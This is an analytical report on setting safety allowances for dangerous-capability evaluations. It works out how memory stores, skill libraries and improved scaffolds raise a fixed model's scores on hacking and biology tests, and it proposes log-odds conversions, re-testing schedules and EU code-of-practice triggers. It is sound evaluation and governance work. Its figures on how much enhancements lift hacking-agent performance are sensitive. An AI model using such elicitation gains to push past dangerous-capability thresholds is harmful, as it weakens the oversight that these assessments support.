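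All these tasks have automatic scores, but much of research doesn't. In a paper described in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what agents do in practice, because they favour tasks that a computer can grade. In the same project, human authors graded agents' research papers and rejected them. The agents in *Beyond Final Scores* mostly combined known techniques, and only three of the 252 best solutions counted as new approaches.

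To meet a threshold such as Anthropic's, for models that could replace its research staff, a model must be able to choose questions and judge results as well as improve a score. Notes can keep an agent from repeating a failed experiment, but it is much less clear that they make the agent better at deciding which experiments are worth doing, since feedback on that may take months.

### Biology

None of the experiments above measures how much memory, skills or a rewritten scaffold would help with dangerous biological work. The closest evidence is about science and medicine more generally, and it is mixed. On SkillsBench, curated skills helped even more in natural science than in cybersecurity. But extra computation barely helped on HealthBench, which grades medical answers against criteria written by physicians. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, and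 the score rose by 0.3 points.

On HealthBench, repeated submissions added about 14 points when the researchers counted the best answer from each attempt. When they counted only the first or last answer, results fell more than on any other benchmark, because models often found a correct answer without recognising it and then replaced it with a worse one. Counting the best answer assumes that somebody can pick it out. A novice planning dangerous laboratory work usually couldn't, and might have to run an experiment to find out which answer was best.

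Slow feedback should reduce the gain from memory and self-improvement. An agent that practises hacking on a resettable target for four months, at an hour per attempt, can complete about 2,900 attempts, each informed by the last. If another agent has to wait two weeks for the result of a laboratory experiment, it can learn from about eight rounds in the same period. A laboratory could run many experiments at once, but what the agent learns from one can't improve another that has already started.

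The results are also harder to interpret. An experiment may fail because the plan was wrong or because someone carried it out badly. Say that a sound plan works 60% of the time in a novice's hands, a flawed one works 10% of the time, and the two are equally likely at the start. After one failure, there is still a 31% chance that the plan was sound:

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 0.31

An agent that writes "this plan doesn't work" after every failure will therefore be wrong almost a third of the time, and the false note may keep it from trying the plan again. Repeating each experiment would make the notes more reliable but leave time for fewer lessons. The cost of materials and the risk of discovery further limit the number of attempts.

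Much of what biology assessments test is written work, such as answering questions or finding mistakes in a plan. An agent can practise these tasks quickly if someone has an answer key. Its score could then rise a good deal without a similar rise in what a novice could achieve in a laboratory with its help. Assessors should therefore avoid adding a gain on written questions directly to an estimate of practical help.

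Slow feedback limits how much an agent can learn by itself, but people and other models can still help it. An expert could correct its plans without waiting for an experiment, and in the bank study corrections helped far more than a simple pass or fail. An expert may need the model less, but could pass the corrected notes on to people who need it more. A later model could also write better instructions for an older one. The allowance for an agent that learns from its own work can therefore reasonably be smaller for biology than for hacking, but slow feedback doesn't justify a smaller allowance for skills and notes that come from other people or models.

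## Calculating an allowance

An assessor who wants a smaller allowance for biology than for hacking needs a unit that works for both. Percentage points are a poor choice because the same gain means different things at different starting scores. An agent that gains eight points from 50% still fails about two tasks in five, while one that gains eight points from 90% fails only a fifth as often as before.

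### Log-odds

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds are 0 at a success rate of 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The size of a gain is the shift A, the new log-odds minus the old. Going from 50% to 58% is a shift of 0.32, while going from 90% to 98% is a shift of 1.69. Going from 2% to 10% is also a shift of 1.69, because the scale is symmetric around 50%.

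Adding A to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^A, so a shift of 0.69 doubles them. A shift in log-odds can't take a score past 100%, but adding points or multiplying percentages can. The agent that went from 10% to 20% on office tasks scored 40% on the hacking test. Applying its office-task shift in log-odds raises that 40% to 60%, whereas adding 10 points gives 50% and doubling gives 80%.

The table puts the main results of the last four sections on this scale.

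| What changed | Before | After | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank notes on web tasks, re-run by Ye and colleagues | 54.8% | 56.3% | 0.06 |
| ReasoningBank notes, original result | 46.7% | 53.9% | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with corrections, average of four attempts (Tablan and colleagues) | 24.8% | 39.7% | 0.69 |
| The same, fourth attempt only | 24.8% | 49.5% | 1.09 |
| Mistral Large reading Sonnet 5's notes | 6.4% | 28.9% | 1.78 |
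| Curated skills on SkillsBench | 33.9% | 50.5% | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-120b with its own GRASP library, unpractised tasks | 8.7% | 56.3% | 2.60 |
| gpt-oss-120b with GPT-5.4's library, unpractised tasks | 8.7% | 77.8% | 3.60 |
| METR's better tools and prompts for GPT-4 | 30% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, from its own first scaffold | 20.0% | 50.0% | 1.39 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, from the best human-built scaffold | 51.0% | 50.0% | −0.04 |
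| Live-SWE-agent | 70.6% | 75.4% | 0.24 |
| Rewritten scaffolds on command-line tasks, told which attempts passed | 67.6% | 69.7% | 0.10 |
| Notes between hacking attempts, if the 40% gain is relative (Wei and colleagues) | 58% | 81% | 1.13 |
| CyberEvolver on hacking tasks, from one attempt | 21.4% | 43.0% | 1.02 |
| CyberEvolver on hacking tasks, from the best of 16 attempts | 29.5% | 43.0% | 0.59 |

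The new unit changes some of the rankings. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points and Mistral Large gained 22.5, but Mistral's shift is larger because it started so low. The low baseline also makes that shift less reliable. Mistral's 6.4% is about six tasks out of 97, and if it had solved two more at baseline, the shift would have been about 1.5 instead of 1.8. Shifts are most reliable when both scores are between 20% and 80%.

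### From log-odds to time horizons

An assessor can turn a shift into a change in time horizon with the curve that METR fits to its results. The curve relates an agent's chance of success p to the length of a task, t, and the agent's time horizon, h:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

Here b is the amount by which log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. With b = 0.6 and a horizon of four hours, an agent has a 50% chance on a four-hour task and about a 35% chance on an eight-hour one. If memory adds the same shift A at every length, the whole curve moves to the right and the horizon grows by a factor of

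2^(A / b)

METR doesn't publish b in this form, but it can be calculated from the 50% and 80% horizons. The log-odds of success are 0 at the 50% horizon and 1.39 at the 80% horizon, so b is 1.39 divided by the number of doublings between the two. In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how its modelling choices affect the results (METR, 2026). In a version of the model where every AI system shares one slope, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 7 hours 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 30 minutes. These are 2.4 doublings apart, so b is about 0.58.

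The curve fitted to Opus 4.6 alone is much flatter, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour 10 minutes, which makes b only 0.41. This is probably misleading, because METR found that a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the fit. When METR treated every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, which implies a b above 0.6. Errors in the estimated task lengths also distort the fit, and correcting for those alone brings b to about 0.54. The shared slope also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than separate slopes did. A fair central value for b is therefore 0.6, and a cautious one is 0.4.

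If b = 0.6, Sonnet 5's shift of 0.69 equals 1.15 doublings of the horizon, which multiplies it by 2.2. If b = 0.4, the shift equals 1.7 doublings, which multiplies the horizon by 3.3. METR's eight-point scaffold gain multiplies the horizon by 1.5.

Dividing the gain by the pace of progress converts it to months. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, so 1.15 doublings is about four months of progress. With these values, each unit of log-odds converts to six months. The four-month figure means that a frozen model with a good memory store can do what a model released four months later could do without one, not that the gain takes four months to build up.

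Months are the least stable of these units. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A shift of 0.69 equals more than seven months at the slowest rate and under three and a half at the fastest. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* also finds that four reasonable models fit the data equally well but disagree strongly about the future. So an assessor should set the allowance in log-odds and use months only to compare it with a margin that someone else has stated in months.

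### The stated margins in the same unit

Some of the margins in use can now go on the same scale as the gains.

| Margin | Horizon factor | Equivalent shift |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff survey: three months | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Anthropic's former rule: six months | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| METR's projection for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| The same, up to METR's 20-hour bound | 7.4 | 1.7 |

A shift of 1.0 is larger than most of the coding and web results in the main table. It is slightly smaller than the gain from notes between hacking attempts and Sonnet 5's gain by its fourth attempt at the bank, and far smaller than gpt-oss-120b's gain from a stronger model's skill library. But this comparison makes the six-month rule look more generous than it is, because the table's figure for the rule includes six months of all progress, including better-trained models, while Anthropic's six months covered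 only new fine-tuning and elicitation methods. METR's larger margins were for OpenAI's next models, not for later gains by a frozen one.

A margin set in months also allows for a larger gain when progress speeds up, even if nobody decides to change it. At METR's first reported doubling time of seven months, a six-month margin allowed for a 1.8-fold gain. It now allows for a 3.2-fold gain. Progress may be even faster inside a leading company, according to the assessment of Anthropic that METR published in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the assessment's central estimate as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times.

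Anthropic's older sixfold buffer can't go in the table because it was measured in effective compute, while METR's curve relates success to task length.

### Whether a gain carries over

A shift measured on one set of tasks often doesn't apply to another, although this calculation assumes that it does. Notes on past work gave Claude Sonnet 5 a shift of 0.69 when it served bank customers and −0.08 when it fixed bugs. An assessor therefore has to pick the result whose conditions most resemble the dangerous work, above all in how often the tasks repeat and how good the feedback is.

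GRASP shows how badly the conversion can go wrong. Its shift of 3.60, taken literally, would multiply the time horizon by 64, turning eight hours into about three months of full-time work. The model mostly learned from the library how to write requests for one piece of medical software. That removed a mistake from many short tasks, but it is almost no evidence of how the model would do on long ones. METR warns that even speculating about the effects of months-long horizons is "fraught", partly because its tasks are self-contained while most human projects of that length need collaboration.

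On the other hand, a memory gain measured on self-contained tasks could be too small for an agent that attacks the same company for months. METR designs its tasks so that someone with little or no prior context, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor, can do them. Notes on past work add less to such tasks than to a job in which knowing the organisation matters.

Horizons measured on benchmarks also look far too long for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's benchmark with data that OpenAI and Google published on research tasks inside the companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is a serious problem for thresholds set in hours, but it matters less for an allowance, which multiplies whatever horizon the assessor has measured. A factor of two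 can be right even if the starting horizon is wrong, as long as success falls with task length at a similar rate on benchmarks and in ordinary work. Nobody seems to have checked whether it does for dangerous tasks.

An assessor should also apply shifts only to average scores, not to single tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose its true chances of success on the three groups are 99%, 1% and 50%, and that memory doubles the odds on every task. The average rises only from 50% to 56%, a shift of 0.24, even though each task shifts by 0.69, because the chances in the first two groups barely change. The average shifts in the table can therefore reflect much larger gains on the tasks that an agent could almost do.

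### A worked example

Suppose again that the threshold on a hacking test is 60% and a model scores 45%. The evaluators gave it 16 attempts at each task and counted the best one. They think sampling error and the capability they missed during testing together justify a shift of 0.25.

The score's log-odds are −0.20 and the threshold's are 0.41, so the model is 0.61 below the threshold. Subtracting the 0.25 allowed for errors in the test leaves 0.36 for later gains.

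The low allowance, 0.1, fits the small gains from notes and rewritten scaffolds on web and command-line tasks. The middle one, 0.6, is close to CyberEvolver's gain over 16 plain attempts. The high one, 1.1, is about Sonnet 5's gain by its fourth attempt at the bank.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance in log-odds | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Estimated later score | 54% | 66% | 76% |
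| Over the 60% threshold? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time horizon, if now 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 6 hours | 10.7 hours |
| Equivalent months of progress | 0.6 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Highest test score that stays under the threshold | 51% | 39% | 28% |

The model passes with the low allowance and fails with the other two. The assessor doesn't have to choose one of the three columns, because the decision depends on whether later gains could exceed 0.36, which would raise the odds of success by more than about 43%. That is easier to argue about than the exact size of the gain. The evidence suggests that gains could exceed 0.36 for a hacking agent whose user can reset the target and keep notes, but the developer can reasonably argue that they couldn't for an agent that makes one attempt at a live network.

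The last row is useful before the test, because a developer that commits to the middle allowance in advance is in effect committing to an alert threshold of 39%, much like the alert thresholds in Google DeepMind's framework.

Weaker models can pass even with the high allowance. Models that scored 22%, 35% and 45% did not pass under the flat allowance of 40 points considered at the start. With the high allowance in log-odds and the same 0.25 for test errors, the 22% score rises to 52%, and that model passes. The model that scored 35% also passes under the middle allowance.

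For a threshold in hours, measurement error can be larger than the allowance. METR's January estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, so double the estimate would still be within the interval. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. This uncertainty is another reason to compare the same model with and without the enhancement on the same tasks.

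### Gains that overlap

Adding separate shifts for memory, skills and the scaffold will usually give too large an allowance, because different enhancements fix the same failures.

Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks. Notes alone would let it solve 20 more, and so would a skill library alone, but 15 of the added tasks are the same in both cases. With both enhancements, it solves 65. Each enhancement alone raises the log-odds of success by 0.81, and adding the two shifts gives an estimate of 77%.

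Published gains often overlap in less obvious ways. CyberEvolver rewrites an agent's skill library along with its prompts, so an assessor who adds the SkillsBench gain to CyberEvolver's counts the benefit of skills twice. The bank agent's rules could also have been stored in a skill library, so its gain may overlap with both. A gain measured from a weak scaffold, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, overlaps with the capability that evaluators missed during the original assessment.

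The discount of 0.6 that Lifland and colleagues applied to each successive category of enhancement would work for log-odds too, but it would be just as arbitrary. Testing the agent with every enhancement switched on is better. If that isn't possible, the largest single shift is a sensible minimum, since a user can always leave out enhancements that don't help. The sum of the shifts is only a rough maximum, because two enhancements together can occasionally produce a larger shift than the sum of their separate ones, for example when a new scaffold makes the agent read notes it hadn't been using.

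### Attempts that the test has already counted

In the worked example, the model had 16 attempts at each task, so the right figure to add was CyberEvolver's gain over the best of 16 attempts, which was 0.59. Adding its gain over a single attempt instead, which was 1.02, would raise the estimate from 65% to 74%. The extra 0.43 is the benefit of having more attempts, which the test score already includes.

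An evaluator who has kept the results of every run can avoid this by recalculating the score for whatever number of attempts a published gain started from. Wei and colleagues use the standard formula. If an agent solves a task in c of n runs, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen runs succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. An agent that succeeds in 3 of 12 runs has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of about 75%.

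The formula requires independent runs, so it doesn't work once the agent carries notes from one attempt to the next, because each run then depends on the ones before it. For those results, Wei and colleagues checked whether any of the first k attempts had succeeded. An evaluator therefore can't estimate the gain from notes by recalculating the results of old runs, and has to run the agent again with notes switched on.

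### The average run or the best one

Most of the shifts in the table are averages, but an attacker can fill several memory stores, test each one, and keep only the best. A memory store is a text file, so anyone can copy it.

The results from Ye and colleagues give a rough idea of how much that helps. On the GitLab tasks, scores with ReasoningBank had a standard deviation of 3.3 points between runs, compared with 2.0 without memory. If the extra variation comes from differences between the memory stores, the stores vary by about 2.7 points. The highest score out of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations, or 5 points, above the mean. About a third of that is luck that won't recur, which leaves a real advantage of a little over 3 points. Near a 50% success rate, that is a shift of about 0.13.

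This is small, but it is twice the average gain from ReasoningBank in the same study. The estimate is very rough, since both standard deviations come from only three runs. Memory increased the variation more on some other groups of tasks and reduced it on a few.

For ordinary users, the average is the better guide, and it can be negative. Shuffling the web tasks turned ReasoningBank's gain into a shift of −0.18. An allowance for deliberate misuse should never go below zero, because an attacker can delete notes that lower performance. It should also assume a full memory store from the first attempt. For Sonnet 5 on the bank tasks, that means using the 1.09 from the fourth attempt rather than the average of 0.69 over all four, if the attacker's tasks repeat as closely as the bank's did.

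People can only choose the best memory store if they can tell which one it is. A hacker with a practice copy of the target can find out by testing each store on it. Someone planning laboratory work mostly has no such test, and should get a result closer to the average.

### Is a made-up number worse than none?

One objection is that the result is a guess that looks precise. The slope b comes from software tasks, the shift comes from a bank or a web browser, and the correction for overlap is a matter of judgement. The number could give a developer false confidence or invite arguments for lowering it. Anthropic had a number and dropped it because the company couldn't defend it.

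A developer that releases the model in the example without further safeguards is relying on later gains staying below 0.36, whether or not anyone has worked that out. Writing this limit down lets an outsider compare it with the published gains, and lets everyone check a year later whether it was right. In 2024, METR gave being able to describe a safety buffer as one reason for wanting a continuous measure of dangerous capability.

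A rough number also does less harm if crossing the threshold triggers more measurement before it triggers expensive safeguards. METR's protocol recommended this for its own early thresholds. Because the tests were so uncertain, METR expected that the right response to a worrying score would often be to pause and build better tests. METR also warned that a company under pressure could design the new tests to give the answer it wants.

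The objection is strongest for biology, where no experiment has measured what memory or skills add to dangerous work, so an assessor would have to take any shift from another field. The assessor can still measure and publish the distance to the threshold, say what kind of gain would close it, and explain why such a gain does or doesn't seem likely, without estimating the gain's size.

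## Re-testing in place of a larger margin

A developer that re-tests a model every three months needs a smaller allowance than one that re-tests it once a year. The allowance only has to cover the gain that builds up before the developer can act on the next test. If later gains add g to the log-odds of success each month, then

allowance = g × (T + d)

where T is the number of months between tests and d is the number of months the developer needs to run the next test and add safeguards.

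In the worked example, a model scored 45% on a hacking test with a threshold of 60%, and the evaluators set aside 0.25 for errors in the test. Suppose gains add 0.08 a month and the developer needs one month to respond.

| | Test every three months | Test every twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance in log-odds | 0.32 | 1.04 |
| Estimated later score | 59% | 75% |
| Over the 60% threshold? | No | Yes |
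| Highest test score that stays under the threshold | 46% | 29% |

The 0.08 is an assumption. The experiments on memory count tasks or attempts, not months, so they don't give a monthly rate.

Gains may not build up steadily either. An agent that keeps meeting the same kind of task could do most of its learning in the first few weeks. If 0.80 of the year's 1.04 arrived in the first four months, quarterly testing would cut the first allowance only from 1.04 to 0.80. Gains can also arrive all at once, when someone publishes a better scaffold or a newer model writes a skill library. AISI therefore suggests re-testing after events as well as at intervals, for example when a model gets new tools or a longer context window, or when outside research lets users draw new capabilities out of it.

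### Filling the memory store before the test

An evaluator can measure part of the later gain in advance by giving the agent a memory store that is already full. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a careful way to do this, used to study whether agents leak more private information and make more unauthorised commitments as their memory grows. The researchers first ran an agent through 1,867 emails from one mailbox at the energy company Enron. Violations increased over time, but they also increased for an agent with no memory, because the emails became more sensitive as Enron headed for collapse.

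To isolate the effect of memory, they saved copies of the store after different numbers of emails or other tasks. They then gave the agent the same set of requests with each copy, without letting it write anything new, and compared the results with those of an agent with no memory. Violations due to memory tended to increase with the length of the history. The experiment did not measure dangerous capability, but an evaluator could replace the requests with hacking tasks. If success rose from 45% with an empty store to 54% after 100 practice tasks and 55% after 400, the evaluator would have little reason to expect much more improvement from further notes of the same kind.

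Freezing the store also makes attempts independent, as the ordinary pass@k formula requires. When Tablan and colleagues had two models read each other's notes, they turned off writing and feedback so that every attempt used an identical store. The evaluator should also try a store or skill library from a stronger model, since testing a model only with its own notes can greatly underestimate what it could do with better ones.

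The main drawback of re-testing is the number of runs it takes. Each store in the bank experiment took 388 simulated conversations to fill. METR uses about 1,000 runs for a single time horizon measurement, so repeating that measurement with four sizes of store would take about 4,000 runs, plus the practice needed to fill the stores. A store full of working notes on hacking or pathogens would also be dangerous in itself, and the evaluator would have to guard it.

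Even then, the test covers only the histories the evaluator thought of. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) notes that most evaluations of memory still use histories and test questions fixed in advance, while both keep changing in real use. And no evaluator can include notes from a model that doesn't exist yet. Tablan and colleagues ran their test on bank tasks, and similar tests of skill libraries used medical software. The company assessments described earlier show no sign of a filled store.

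### Running old weights in new scaffolds

Evaluators could instead repeat the test as scaffolds improve, keeping the model and tasks the same. METR has come close to doing this. It made similar checks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, and later with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, before trying Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in commercial scaffolds. None of the earlier checks showed a major improvement. METR expects to keep making these comparisons as new models come out.

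That programme will show whether new scaffolds help new models. To set an allowance, the assessor needs to know whether a scaffold from 2027 helps a model from 2025, which requires re-testing models that most evaluators have stopped testing.

METR's results are also mostly about software, and hacking tests may show larger gains. According to a summary by techUK, a British trade association, AISI found that better scaffolding with more tools consistently raised scores on its cyber evaluations. A re-test should use the latest scaffold and the budget an attacker can afford at the time, because tokens may have become cheaper since the first test.

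Re-testing a model involves more work than running the tasks again. METR could in theory finish its 1,000 runs in about a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks because staff have to set up the model, repair broken tasks and check for cheating. Evaluators will struggle to re-test old models if they can't keep up with new ones, and in May 2026 METR still had no published time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

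The evaluator also has to rerun the old setup alongside the new one, because the test itself changes. When METR removed seven faulty tasks from its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model's time horizon rose by about 28%, and so did GPT-5's. Comparing a new score without those tasks to an old score with them would have shown a gain of about 28% even if the agent had not improved.

Some real gains will be too large for the test to measure. METR's main task suite gives unreliable results above 16 hours, and METR notes that none of its roughly 230 tasks is longer than 30 hours. The harder tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used extend the range, but an evaluator who switches to them must also test the old setup on them.

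*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) proposes an experiment that would help show which changes deserve a re-test. An evaluator would hold the model fixed and compare four scaffolds: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them for later rounds. For each, the evaluator would record how much each round of revision adds and how many tasks the agent can solve at least once in many attempts. If the second number doesn't change, the scaffolds aren't extending what the model can do, and there is less need to track them. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have not run the experiment.

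They argue that companies mostly schedule assessments around training, so a scaffold rewritten between two assessments goes unnoticed. This is true of some frameworks but too strong as a general claim. Their examples include Anthropic's fourfold and six-month triggers, but the six-month trigger counted improvements in scaffolding until the company dropped both in February 2026. One of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues compared also promises to check at least every six months for progress in post-training enhancements, "including fine-tuning and tooling". Stelling and colleagues gave that company 50% on this criterion.

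### Checking old forecasts

An assessor who writes down an allowance can later check whether it was large enough by testing the model again with the notes and scaffolds that have appeared since, as METR recommended in its 2024 guidelines.

METR has made such a comparison for successive models. In March 2025 it described two possible trends, with time horizons doubling every seven months or every four. METR later found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes fell between the two predictions and within the 95% interval of both. The result was consistent with both trends, but the intervals were too wide to show which was right. METR's next forecast was a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026, which can be compared with the measurement of GPT-5.4 it added that month. These checks cover new models, though, and there seem to be no published checks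 of a forecast for one frozen model with a growing memory store.

Correcting the next allowance takes some care. Suppose an assessor allowed 0.6 for each of three models, and six months later they had gained 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The average is 0.53, which makes 0.6 look slightly generous, but one model went 0.3 over its allowance. An assessor who wants a margin that usually holds should look at the largest gains. If past and future gains come from the same distribution, the chance that the next gain will be larger than all n earlier ones is

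1 / (n + 1)

Using the largest of three past gains as the allowance therefore leaves a 25% chance that the allowance will be too small. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 past gains. A developer that re-tested one model every quarter would need almost five years to collect them, and the later gains would probably differ from the early ones. Developers could collect enough much sooner by pooling results for similar models and tasks.

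The check adds little work when someone is already re-testing, provided the original assessor recorded the tasks, scaffold, number of attempts and token budget. It can't help with the first forecast, and it may give false comfort if a new kind of scaffold appears after years of small gains. The EU's code of practice gives developers a reason to start keeping these records, because the European Commission lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the things a safety margin should take into account.

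### What would trigger a re-test under the European code

The code has three provisions that could lead a company to look at a model again after release.

Measure 1.2 covers the lighter evaluations that a company runs at trigger points it chooses. If the results look worrying, the company must broaden or deepen the assessment, or do a full assessment.

Measure 3.5 requires the company to monitor the model for as long as it is on the market by gathering information about its capabilities and effects, for example from user feedback, public leaderboards or known malware. If the company runs products built on the model, it must monitor the model inside those products too. It must also usually give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Those evaluators could run the re-tests described above without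 waiting for the company.

Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the report it gives the AI Office on each model, with a new full assessment, when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Such grounds include a material change in the model's capabilities, tools or integration into other systems. For its most capable models, the company must also give the AI Office an update every six months.

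Adding a memory feature to a product could fall under all three. The code's definition of a model includes versions with different tools. If a company deliberately makes a change serious enough to require an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

A memory store that slowly fills up is a harder case. Measure 1.2 covers it only if the company chose a trigger based on time or on the amount of stored experience. Monitoring should detect the growth in the company's own products, but a customer may keep the model's notes on a private server that the company never sees. Under Measure 7.6, a material gain in capability should require an update even if the weights stay the same, but the duty begins only when the company has reasonable grounds to believe the gain has happened. The six-month update has a similar gap. A company can skip it if the model's capabilities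 and affordances haven't changed, and a company that looked only at the weights might conclude that they hadn't.

The company can close much of this gap itself. Measure 7.2 requires it to list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. In the worked example, it could write that the case fails if memory, skills and scaffolds together add more than 0.36 to the log-odds of success. If a re-test then showed a larger gain, that condition would be met, which is a ground for an update under Measure 7.6. Combined with a quarterly trigger under Measure 1.2, this would let the AI Office check the allowance.

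### Models that nobody can recall

Re-testing can replace a larger margin only if the developer can act on a bad result. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats a changing deployment as a series of short periods in which little changes, with a new evaluation for each. While the model stays on secure servers, the developer can notice a dangerous gain and respond by adding safeguards or withdrawing access. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can still measure the gain but can't do much about it. The code lists withdrawal and recall among a company's options, but neither deletes the copies people already have. The code's monitoring duty also ends when the company stops offering the model, even though those copies keep working.

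The allowance for such a model therefore has to cover every later enhancement, not just those expected before the next test. Evaluators can't simulate all of those enhancements during an assessment. Redwood Research points out that a test team can stand in for a particular group of attackers, but probably not for the whole machine learning research community.

If we extend the earlier calculation to three years, gains of 0.08 a month add up to 2.88, and only a model that scored 6% or less would stay under the threshold. A shift that large is possible, since GPT-5.4's skill library gave gpt-oss-120b a larger one on a medical benchmark, but gains are unlikely to continue at a steady rate for years when the weights never change. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that any fixed model has a ceiling that no scaffold can raise, which is plausible but unproven. For open weights, an assessor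 should try to estimate that ceiling instead of a monthly rate, for instance by testing the model with the best instructions experts can write.

The allowance can stop growing once an equally capable model without safeguards is freely available, because attackers then gain little from using the assessed model. But a developer can't safely count on this in advance, because that would mean relying on someone else to release a dangerous model first.

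Theft raises the same problem for companies that never meant to publish their weights. A company can use the short allowance for the copy on its own servers, but it needs the long one for a copy that might be stolen. If a model passes with the short allowance but fails with the long one, its safety depends on preventing theft, so the company's security should be strong enough for a model that is already over the threshold.

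A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still re-test the model first. The code's examples of safety measures include holding back the weights at first and widening access in stages. Six months of hosted use would let the developer see how much real agents gain from their notes and try new scaffolds as they appear, while it can still decide not to publish.
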